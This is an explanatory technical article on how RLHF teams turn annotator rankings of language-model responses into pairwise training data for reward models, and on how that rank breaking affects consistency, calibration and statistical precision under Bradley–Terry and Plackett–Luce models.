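# How Converting Annotator Rankings into Pairwise Training Signals Distorts Learned Rewards

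## How a ranked list becomes training pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce responses that people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect annotators' judgements about which responses are better and use them to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores.

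A reward model assigns a single score, the reward, to a response to a prompt, and is trained to predict which responses annotators prefer. Engineers use a learned score because the last step of RLHF needs scores for far more responses than annotators could read, and nobody has a formula for a good answer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into the reward. Any systematic error in the reward becomes part of the training target for the language model being trained with RLHF.

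Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores. Two annotators may agree about which of two responses is better even if one gives it 7 out of 10 and the other gives it 5. Ranking several responses at once also saves effort, because the annotator reads the prompt and each response only once. A full ranking of nine responses determines the order of all 36 pairs.

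The standard reward-model loss takes pairs, so engineers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons. For example, "A above B above C" becomes "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C". Splitting a ranking this way and treating the comparisons as independent is called rank breaking. Full breaking keeps every pair, which gives K(K−1)/2 pairs from a complete ranking of K responses. The comparisons are not actually independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Whether treating them as independent distorts the learned rewards depends on which pairs engineers keep and on how the annotators rank.

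### The InstructGPT procedure

The historical precedent for this conversion is InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 training prompts. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation, annotators saw two responses at a time. To speed up collection, the InstructGPT team had them rank between four and nine responses for each prompt. An annotator first rated each response separately from 1 to 7, then sorted all the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed.

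The team then extracted every pair. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,000 rankings expand to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the tied ones, which the team dropped. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the response that the annotator ranked higher in a pair, y_l for the one ranked lower, and r(x, y) for the reward. The loss for one prompt is

loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

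where the sum runs over all the pairs from that prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of this quantity over prompts as small as possible.

Each term depends only on the gap between two rewards. When the preferred response already scores well above the other, σ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the pair contributes almost nothing. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a pair pushes the two rewards apart. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, falls to about 0.05 when the preferred response is ahead by 3, and rises towards 1 as the preferred response falls further behind. No pair records how much better the annotator found one response, so the reward model has to infer the size of a gap from how consistently similar comparisons come out the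 same way.

The fraction in front of the sum divides by the number of pairs, so a pair from a list of nine counts 1/36, a pair from a list of four counts 1/6, and the two prompts have equal total weight. The team also kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. This saves computation, since nine responses need nine scorings, while 36 separate pairs would need 72. It also avoided the overfitting that Lambert says occurred when the pairs were shuffled into one dataset.

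Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A reward model that only reproduced one annotator's order would miss this disagreement, so it is more useful to predict the probability that annotators would prefer one response to another.

### What public recipes do now

Public recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly require less from annotators than a ranking of nine responses. Private practice may differ; Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of the process. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer line. The newest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has just over 40,000 samples, each with two responses from different language models. Three to five annotators judged each sample on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better"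 to "Response 2 is much better". The scale has no option for a tie, though annotators could reject both responses as invalid.

For each sample, the team kept the three judgements that agreed best. They discarded samples where even those three were far apart, and averaged and rounded the judgements for the others. Some averages came out at zero because annotators had preferred different responses. The team published those samples but left them out of reward-model training. This procedure needs no rank breaking, since a list of two responses is already a pair. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, describes a similar reward model, trained on one preferred and one dispreferred response per prompt.

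Longer ranked lists are still used when the judge is a language model, prompted to rate or compare responses. This judge model can rate a large pool of candidates cheaply, and its ratings put the candidates in order. Engineers seldom keep every pair from that order. Pukdee and colleagues describe the common scheme, best-of-N, in which engineers generate N responses and take the best as the chosen one. Engineers then pair it with either a random response from the rest ("best-vs-random") or the worst ("best-vs-worst").

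Several recent recipes follow this pattern with variations. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that gave most candidates an integer score from 1 to 10. The developers paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one, broke ties at random, and allowed up to two rejected responses per prompt. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) scored four candidates per prompt and paired the best eligible one with the lowest-scoring of the rest. It kept the pair only if the composite scores differed by at least 1.0 and the chosen response had the longer final answer.

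Both teams used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the InstructGPT loss, with a reward computed from the language model's own probabilities, so a bias in the choice of pairs can affect training in the same way.

The older open datasets have a similar origin. UltraFeedback contains 61,000 pairs rated by GPT-4, and the preference mixture for the Tülu 3 models contains 270,000 rated by GPT-4o, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). UltraFeedback paired the best response with a random lower-rated one.

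Turning ratings into pairs loses information that a direct comparison would capture. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025), annotators rated two responses separately and then chose between them. When the two had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, a preference missed by any rule that treats equal ratings as equal quality. In early experiments, pairs derived from ratings also trained reward models less well than pairs from direct comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that annotators form different expectations when they rate responses one at a time.

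A finer scale should remove most exact ties. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) had a judge rate each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Each aspect's score was the average of the five digits, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so it could be 3.72 instead of 4. The final score was the mean of the four aspect scores. Two responses can then differ by only 0.01, which hardly indicates a preference.

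Recipes still use every pair in one case, when a generative reward model writes out a comparison of two responses before scoring them. During the reinforcement-learning stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model compared all pairs of the responses sampled for a prompt, and the developers combined the results into rewards. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model of this type on human preferences, showing it each pair in both orders. K responses give K(K−1)/2 pairs, as in InstructGPT, but the model judges each pair separately instead of taking its preferences from a ranking, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible in a ranking.

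### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The InstructGPT loss comes from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive number, its strength s. The Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that response i beats response j at

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The odds of i against j are then s_i to s_j. A reward is the logarithm of a strength, so s = e^r, and dividing through by s_i turns the formula into P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j). This is the expression inside the logarithm of the InstructGPT loss. For a single pair, minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the annotator's choice. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison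 with another reward.

For whole rankings the matching model is Plackett–Luce. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the last. At each stage the chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of everything still available. If the numbers 1 to K label the responses in the order the annotator ranked them,

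P(1, 2, …, K) = [s_1 / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K)] × [s_2 / (s_2 + … + s_K)] × … × [s_K / s_K]

The last factor is always 1, so with two responses only the first factor matters and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this model to study the InstructGPT procedure and distinguish two ways of fitting rewards to rankings. One maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the rankings; the other splits each ranking into pairs and fits Bradley–Terry to those.

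Much of the later argument depends on a property of Plackett–Luce that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a choice from any set containing i and j, the probability of picking i divided by the probability of picking j is s_i/s_j, because both probabilities have the set's total strength as their denominator, which cancels. Adding or removing another response therefore changes both probabilities but not their ratio.

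The property holds for complete rankings as well as single choices. The annotator sets the order of i and j at the first stage where they pick one of the two. Given that they pick i or j at that stage, the chance that they pick i is s_i/(s_i + s_j), whatever else is on the list. So in a Plackett–Luce ranking of nine responses, i ranks above j as often as i would beat j if an annotator saw only those two.

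### An example with three responses

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, their rewards are the natural logarithms of these numbers, about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B with probability 4/6 (0.667), A beats C with probability 4/5 (0.8), and B beats C with probability 2/3 (0.667).

Under Plackett–Luce, the annotator picks A from all three, then B from the remaining two, so the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381. Full breaking turns the same ranking into three pairs, treats them as independent, and multiplies their probabilities, giving 0.667 × 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.356. The two calculations give different probabilities for all six possible orders.

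| Order, best first | Plackett–Luce probability | Product of the three pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.822 |

The products sum to less than 1 because three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes and only six of them are orders. The other two are cycles, one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and one in which all three results are reversed. Each cycle has probability 0.089 under independence, and together they account for the missing 0.178. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so treating its comparisons as independent assigns probability to outcomes that never happen.

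Dividing every product by 0.822 makes the column add up to 1, but the probabilities still don't match Plackett–Luce. The order A, B, C would then have probability 0.432, further from the Plackett–Luce value of 0.381 than before, and A would finish above B with probability 0.703 instead of 0.667. Plackett–Luce also makes B, A, C more probable than A, C, B, while the product makes them equally probable.

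The negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of A, B, C is 0.965. The pairwise loss, meaning the Bradley–Terry log loss summed over the pairs from the ranking, is 0.405 + 0.223 + 0.405 = 1.034. (The InstructGPT version divides by three and gives 0.345.) The pairwise loss is therefore not the negative log-likelihood of the ranking, even when annotators behave exactly as Plackett–Luce describes. The learned rewards may still be correct, because a loss can reach its minimum at the true rewards without being a negative log-likelihood. In the table, the three orders with A above B have Plackett–Luce probabilities 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095, which sum to 0.667 up to rounding, the same probability Bradley–Terry gives for A above B. The two models agree in this way on every individual pair, but summing the pairwise losses treats the pairs as independent when they come from the same ranking.

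### Calibration

A reward model can put responses in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. A model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match the frequencies observed in fresh judgements. Across all comparisons where it gives one response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, annotators judging anew should prefer that response 70% of the time. Doubling every reward in the example would change the strengths to 16, 4 and 1. A would still come first and C last, but the predicted chance that A beats B would rise from 0.667 to 0.8. A test that checks only which response scored higher would not detect this change. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) extend the definition from pairs to partial and complete rankings. They prove that a model calibrated for complete rankings is also calibrated for pairs, but that a model calibrated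 for pairs may not be calibrated for complete rankings.

### Where distortion can enter

Between the annotator's screen and the finished reward model, the learned rewards can go wrong at the following points.

- Each response has a display position, the place where the annotator sees it. If annotators favour the first or the last response on the screen, that preference enters every pair containing it, and the reward model may credit the response's quality for what its position did.
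- Annotators may not choose as Plackett–Luce describes. The odds between A and B may shift when C is present, and an annotator may take care over the top of the list and hurry through the bottom. Different annotators may also have different strengths in mind for the same responses.
- Two responses may seem equally good. Forcing a choice, dropping the pair and breaking the tie at random each produce different training data from the same opinion.
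- The annotator may give only a partial ranking, one that leaves some order unstated, such as a best choice or a top three. Engineers may also keep only some pairs from a complete ranking. In best-vs-worst pairing, the ranking itself decides which pairs survive, so the surviving pairs are no longer a fair sample of how A fares against B.
- Pairs from one ranking overlap. Counting 36 of them as 36 separate pieces of evidence overstates how much the annotator has revealed, and without the division in the InstructGPT loss a prompt with nine responses would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four.
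- Training may stop too early or run too long, or the reward model may be unable to represent the true rewards. The gaps between rewards can then be too narrow or too wide even if every pair was sound, and the predicted probabilities miss the observed frequencies.

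## What the pairwise loss estimates when every response is ranked

In the best case, annotators rank every response and choose exactly as Plackett–Luce describes. Full breaking is then consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true rewards, up to a constant that comparisons cannot determine, as the amount of data grows without limit. This holds even though the pairwise model is wrong about whole rankings and allows cycles that no ranking can contain.

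### Why a wrong model has the right optimum

With unlimited data, training minimises the average pairwise loss over all the rankings that annotators might give. Write p_ij for the probability that an annotator ranks response i above response j. For one list of responses,

average loss = Σ [ −p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) − (1 − p_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i) ]

with one term for each pair. This formula does not require the pairs to be independent, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however closely the parts depend on each other. The overlap between pairs affects which results occur together in a ranking, but the average loss depends only on how often each result occurs.

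Each term is smallest when σ(r_i − r_j) equals p_ij. Nine responses give 36 probabilities to match but only eight independent gaps between rewards, so no set of rewards can generally match arbitrary probabilities. Under Plackett–Luce, however, i ranks above j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j), whatever else is on the list. The true rewards therefore match all 36 probabilities, which minimises every term and hence their sum.

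In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the average loss is 1.773 at the true rewards. It rises to 1.986 if every reward doubles and to 1.845 if every reward halves, even though the order of the responses stays the same. The pairwise loss therefore recovers the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove the general version. They measure the mismatch between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the models give to rankings drawn from the true model. The true rewards minimize this divergence when used in the pairwise model. The proof requires the comparisons to be connected, meaning that a chain of lists with shared items links every item to every other. A single complete list always meets this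 condition.

Rescaling the pairwise model to rule out cycles would make it exaggerate A's chance of finishing above B. Fitting the rescaled model to Plackett–Luce rankings would therefore make the gaps between rewards too narrow.

### Average ranks and the Borda count

Han and Xu also show that the pairwise loss is minimized when the number of responses that each response beats equals, on average, the model's expected number. For response i, the expected number is the sum of σ(r_i − r_j) over the other responses j. The two match because the slope of the loss with respect to r_i depends on the difference between them, and the slope is zero at the minimum.

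A response ranked third out of nine beats six others, and in general a response's number of wins is K minus its rank. The condition therefore requires each response's average observed rank to equal its expected rank under the fitted rewards. In the running example the expected ranks are 1.53 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.47 for C. If the observed averages approach these values, the fitted strengths approach 4, 2 and 1.

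Counting wins in this way is a voting method called the Borda count, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. When many annotators rank the same set of responses, the pairwise estimate depends only on the responses' Borda totals. The estimated rewards have the same order as the totals, and solving the equations gives the gaps between the rewards.

Average ranks leave out some of the information in the rankings. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every response has an average rank of 2, so the pairwise loss gives all three the same reward. Maximising the Plackett–Luce probability instead puts B's reward about 0.35 above the other two, because B is never chosen first but is always chosen second. If the annotators instead split equally between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the average ranks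 are again all 2, but both methods give the three responses equal rewards.

Neither pattern would persist in a large sample from a single Plackett–Luce model, so the example does not contradict consistency. It does show that the two methods can disagree on small samples, which affects precision, and on mixed populations of annotators, where the model is wrong. Reducing a single ranking to win counts loses no information, since the counts 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 0 give the full order of the nine responses.

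### Why some papers call full breaking inconsistent

Whether full breaking is consistent depends on the data, so two results that seem to contradict each other are both correct. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013) that full breaking is consistent. Khetan and Oh write in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) that its error is "strictly bounded away from zero even with infinite samples".

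Azari Soufiani and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks every item, and they estimate strengths with a balance condition instead of the log loss. For each item, the total strength of the opponents it beat should equal the item's own strength multiplied by its number of losses. At the true strengths, the two quantities are equal on average for each pair, because s_i/(s_i + s_j) × s_j equals s_j/(s_i + s_j) × s_i.

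Azari Soufiani and colleagues also give a test for methods that keep only some pairs. Among the rankings from which a method keeps the pair i and j, the odds of i ranking above j must still be s_i to s_j. Full breaking passes because it keeps every pair from every ranking. Adjacent breaking, which keeps only pairs of neighbours, fails unless all the strengths are equal. In the running example, the odds of A ranking above C are 4 to 1 overall, but only 2.75 to 1 when they are neighbours. The odds are lower because adjacent breaking drops this pair from the most common order, A, B, C, in which A ranks above C.

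The log loss needs a separate proof, which Zhao and Xia (2018) give in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*. They identify exactly which selections of pairs make the log loss consistent for complete Plackett–Luce rankings, and full breaking with equal weights is one of them.

Khetan and Oh study annotators who leave some of the order unstated. Their "full rank-breaking" keeps every pair whose order is clear from the annotator's answer and weights all these pairs equally. In their six-item illustration, this yields 13 of the 15 possible pairs because the answer leaves the other two unordered. Their remark about infinite samples follows an example in which each annotator names only the item in a certain position, such as fourth, and leaves the items above and below it unordered. They class complete rankings separately as "traditional" data, for which they say efficient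 pairwise methods achieve the best possible error rate.

They cite work by Azari Soufiani and co-authors for the inconsistency. The follow-up to the 2013 paper, *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014), again starts from full rankings and characterises which selections of position pairs give consistent estimates. Some selections, such as adjacent breaking, give inconsistent estimates even when the annotator ranked every response.

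A small example shows how missing order causes the bias. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and annotators report only the worst of the three. If they name C, we know that A and B both beat C, but not how A compares with B. A is the worst in 10.5% of Plackett–Luce rankings, B in 28.6% and C in 61.0%. We can compare A and C only when one of them is the worst, so A beats C with odds of 61.0 to 10.5, or 5.8 to 1, instead of 4 to 1. Even with unlimited data of this kind, fitting the pairwise loss gives strengths of about 5.8, 2.1 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

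In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) warn that rank breaking can be inconsistent for partial rankings. But they also prove an error bound for ordinary, equally weighted rank breaking when each person ranks all the items on a list. This bound is comparable to the one they obtain for a loss that uses the whole ranking.

The literature uses "partial" in two senses. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) use "partial ranking" for a complete ranking of some of the items in a larger collection. An annotator who puts nine responses in order has given a partial ranking in this sense, because many other responses exist. Khetan and Oh use "partial" for an answer that leaves the order of the listed items incomplete. Hajek and colleagues find full breaking nearly optimal for the first kind, and Khetan and Oh find it inconsistent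 for the second, so their results don't conflict.

### When each prompt has only one ranking

These consistency results mostly concern a fixed collection of items, such as sports teams or films, that each have their own reward and appear in many rankings. Hajek and colleagues count the total number of places on annotators' lists. For n items, this total must grow at least in proportion to n for any method to work, and a total proportional to n log n is enough for full breaking if the lists are random. Han and Xu let the number of items grow and require even the worst-estimated reward to approach its true value. In balanced designs, their proof needs the number of lists containing a typical item to grow faster than (log n)³.

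Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward-model data with data from a chatbot arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. The arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues state that estimating N separate scores from random pairs theoretically requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

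Longer lists raise the number of pairs but don't remove the problem. Rankings of nine give 4N pairs for N responses, eight times as many as splitting the responses into separate pairs. Each response still appears in only one ranking, by one annotator, so the extra pairs come from the same annotator's opinion.

If every response had its own freely adjustable reward, one ranking per prompt could not determine the rewards. Zhao and Xia prove that the pairwise estimate is finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In a single ranking the top response never loses, so no chain leads to it. The pairwise loss therefore keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen, whatever the true strengths are. For the ranking A, B, C, rewards of (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 0.75, (6, 3, 0) give 0.10, and (10, 5, 0) give 0.01.

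Comparisons between prompts are also missing, because annotators rank responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore form thousands of unconnected groups. In an example from Negahban and colleagues, nobody compares a car with a phone, so adding a constant to every car's score changes none of the predicted choices. Similarly, the rankings aren't enough to determine whether a reward of 2 on one prompt means the same as a reward of 2 on another, though this doesn't affect the predicted preferences between responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would connect the groups.

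### What a neural reward model adds

Reward models can learn from such sparse data because they compute each reward from the response's text instead of fitting a separate one for every response. A ranking on one prompt therefore changes the rewards for similar responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to statisticians who, in the 1970s, predicted a competitor's ability from measured features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two competitors' features. The same items then don't need to appear in many comparisons, because every comparison provides evidence about the same weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume a linear reward in their proof that splitting Plackett–Luce rankings into pairs gives a convergent estimate.

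Negahban and colleagues analyse a setting where each user has personal tastes and provides only one ranking. They assume that a few hidden factors explain everyone's preferences, so the method can share information between users. But each user's own factors must still be estimated from that user's one ranking, so their error bound falls as the lists get longer, but adding users alone does not bring it to zero. A reward model receives the prompt's text as input, so it does not have to infer everything about a prompt from its ranking.

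Sun and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for simple feed-forward networks trained to compute a reward from a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and the gaps between its rewards approach the true gaps over most of the embedding space. The theorem requires that the true reward depend only on the embedding, that preference probabilities vary smoothly with it, and that training end close to the lowest loss the network can reach.

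The theorem gives little idea of how many comparisons are enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−a/(a+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of values in the embedding, and a is larger for smoother preferences. With a = 4 and d = 1,000, a million times as much data would reduce the bound by only about 5%. Real reward models may do far better than this worst case, for example if preferences depend on only a few directions in the embedding. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual practice of training the language model along with the extra layer, which changes the embedding.

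Sun and colleagues also show that accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate rewards. An error of 0.01 in the probability shifts the reward gap by about 0.04 when the probability is near 0.5, but by about 0.5 when it is near 0.98, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. They conclude that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. A complete ranking of nine responses will usually include some lopsided pairs, such as the best and the worst, and these provide little information about the exact size of their reward gap.

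Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several candidates only needs to put them in the right order, so the exact gaps between rewards may matter less. Reinforcement learning averages rewards over many responses, so the sizes of the gaps affect the average.

The theorem covers separate pairs, but the argument about the average loss extends to rankings. For each prompt, the true rewards minimise every pair's term at once, so they also minimise the total over all prompts, provided the reward model can represent them. The overlap between pairs changes how much data the model needs, but not the rewards it converges to.

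If the reward model cannot represent the true rewards, the terms conflict again. For example, a model that cannot detect factual errors might give the same reward to two answers that annotators clearly distinguish. The learned rewards are then a compromise across all the pairs that depends on how much weight each pair has. A Plackett–Luce loss would generally produce a different compromise, even with unlimited data.

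The Plackett–Luce assumption is also hard to check with only one ranking per prompt. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that annotators add personal biases to it, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic curve. This holds when the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Hajek and colleagues note that sorting responses by utilities with such biases also produces Plackett–Luce rankings. If many annotators ranked the same nine responses, engineers could check whether the observed frequencies fit the model. A single ranking shows only that A came above B once, which is compatible with a 0.55 or a 0.95 probability of A ranking above B.

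## Correlated pairs: precision, weighting and overfitting

With enough complete Plackett–Luce rankings, full breaking recovers the right rewards. With a limited number, the overlap between pairs matters, because the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 separate comparisons. Software that treats the pairs as independent therefore reports error bars that are too narrow. The overlap also affects how to weight lists of different lengths, how easily a neural reward model overfits, and how to set aside test data.

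### Why the pairs are correlated

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally good. If annotators compare A with B and A with C on separate occasions, A wins both comparisons with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In a ranking, A beats both whenever it comes first, which has probability 1/3. Learning that A beat B in the ranking raises the chance that A also beat C from 1/2 to 2/3, because the first result suggests that this annotator thought well of A. The correlation between the two results is 1/3. Under Plackett–Luce, pairs with no response in common are uncorrelated.

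Mistakes spread through the pairs in the same way. If an annotator misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, 8 of the 36 labels flip, whereas swapping two neighbours flips only one. In 100 rankings of nine equally good responses, moving one response from first to last in a single ranking lowers its estimated reward by about 0.04 relative to each of the other eight. Flipping one label in 100 separate comparisons of two responses also changes the gap between their estimated rewards by about 0.04, but it affects no other gap.

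### Composite likelihood and the sandwich variance

Zhao and Xia analyse rank breaking as a form of composite marginal likelihood. A composite likelihood multiplies the probabilities of small parts of the data, which in the pairwise loss are the pairs, as if those parts were independent. The product can be wrong for the data as a whole even when each probability is correct for its own part.

The precision of such an estimate depends on two quantities. For a single unknown reward, the calculation goes as follows.

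1. The curvature, H, measures how sharply the average loss from one ranking bends upwards around the true reward. A pair in which one response wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the responses are evenly matched.
2. At the true reward, the slope of the loss is zero on average, but the slope from any particular ranking usually is not. The variance of this slope from one ranking to the next is J.
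3. Near its minimum the loss is roughly a parabola, so a slope of G shifts the minimum by G/H. With N rankings, the estimate therefore has variance J/(N × H²).

With several rewards, H and J become matrices and the variance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/N. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. It is also called the Godambe variance, after V. P. Godambe.

If the pairs were independent, J would equal H and the variance would be H⁻¹/N, which is what ordinary logistic regression software reports. Overlap leaves H unchanged but changes J, because the slopes of pairs that share a response tend to reinforce each other. Analysts can estimate J by summing the slopes of the pairs in each ranking and measuring how much these sums vary between rankings.

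### How many independent pairs a ranking is worth

The calculation is simplest when annotators repeatedly rank the same K equally good responses. The slope for each response is then the difference between its actual number of wins and the expected number, (K − 1)/2. Each of its K − 1 comparisons has variance 1/4, so independent comparisons would give a total variance of (K − 1)/4. In a ranking, each comparison also has a covariance of 1/12 with each of the other K − 2, which gives

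variance of wins = (K − 1)/4 + (K − 1)(K − 2)/12 = (K − 1)(K + 1)/12

This is (K + 1)/3 times the variance for independent comparisons. The same result follows from the response's rank, which is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to K and therefore has variance (K² − 1)/12.

The same factor applies to the off-diagonal entries, which are −1/4 in H and −(K + 1)/12 in J. The variance of every estimated reward gap is therefore (K + 1)/3 times what independent pairs would give. Han and Xu's general variance formula gives the same factor when all rewards are equal.

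Dividing the number of pairs by (K + 1)/3 gives the effective number of pairs, 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)). The last column of the table, derived below, compares full breaking with the Plackett–Luce maximum-likelihood estimate.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | True variance ÷ variance if independent | Effective pairs | Efficiency against Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 96.4% |
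| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 93.9% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.33 | 6.4 | 90.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 10.8 | 87.5% |

For rankings of nine items, the usual formula gives standard errors 55% as large as they should be. A 95% confidence interval for the reward gap would then contain the true gap only about 72% of the time. For rankings of four, it would contain the true gap about 87% of the time.

Longer rankings still use annotators' reading time efficiently. A ranking of nine gives 1.2 effective pairs for each response read, compared with 0.5 when annotators see responses two at a time. This comparison assumes that they rank nine responses as carefully as they compare two. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

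These figures hold even when the same responses don't appear in many rankings. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient with respect to the weights is the sum, over the list, of each response's surplus of wins times its features. When the responses to each prompt are equally good and every list has length K, the factor for the learned weights is again (K + 1)/3, whatever the features are.

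The factor changes when the responses differ in quality. In the running example, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, it is 1.19 for the gap between A and B, 1.30 for A and C, and 1.39 for B and C, compared with 1.33 for three equal responses.

Some preference data has almost no overlap of this kind. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) grouped votes from the chatbot-comparison website Arena by prompt and model pair, using only model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Over 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and keeping only one vote per group changed the estimated preference margins by less than 0.001. The ordinary error bars should be much closer to correct for such data than for pairs taken from rankings.

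### Comparison with the Plackett–Luce estimate

Correcting the error bars does not make the pairwise estimate more precise. If annotators follow Plackett–Luce, maximising the probability of the whole rankings gives the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve. The efficiency of full breaking is the ratio of this variance to the pairwise estimate's variance.

The ratio has a simple form when the responses are equally good. When the annotator chooses from m remaining responses, each has probability 1/m, and the choice provides total information of 1 − 1/m. Summing from m = K down to m = 2 gives K − h, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. By symmetry, the K − 1 independent gaps between rewards share this total equally, so each receives (K − h)/(K − 1).

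The curvature of the pairwise loss is (K − 1)/4 for each of K responses, or K/4 for each gap. Dividing by the factor (K + 1)/3 to allow for overlap leaves 3K/(4(K + 1)). The efficiency is therefore

3K(K − 1) / [4(K + 1)(K − h)]

With four responses, h is 2.083 and the efficiency is 36/38.3, or 93.9%. With nine, h is 2.829 and the efficiency is 216/246.8, or 87.5%, so the pairwise loss needs about 1,143 rankings to match the precision that the Plackett–Luce loss achieves with 1,000. As lists get longer, h becomes negligible compared with K and the efficiency falls towards 75%.

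The efficiency of full breaking also depends on the responses' strengths. When responses A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, full breaking is 99% efficient for estimating the gap between A and B, 96% for A and C, and 93% for B and C. When all three are equally strong, it is 96% efficient for each gap.

Zhu and colleagues give the general result for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features (Theorem 4.3). As the number of rankings grows, both the Plackett–Luce and the pairwise estimates approach a normal distribution around the true weights. The variance of the Plackett–Luce estimate is the inverse of the Fisher information, as is usual for maximum likelihood. The pairwise estimate has a sandwich variance. Its middle term sums the slopes of all the pairs from a ranking and multiplies the sum by itself, so it includes the covariance between every two pairs.

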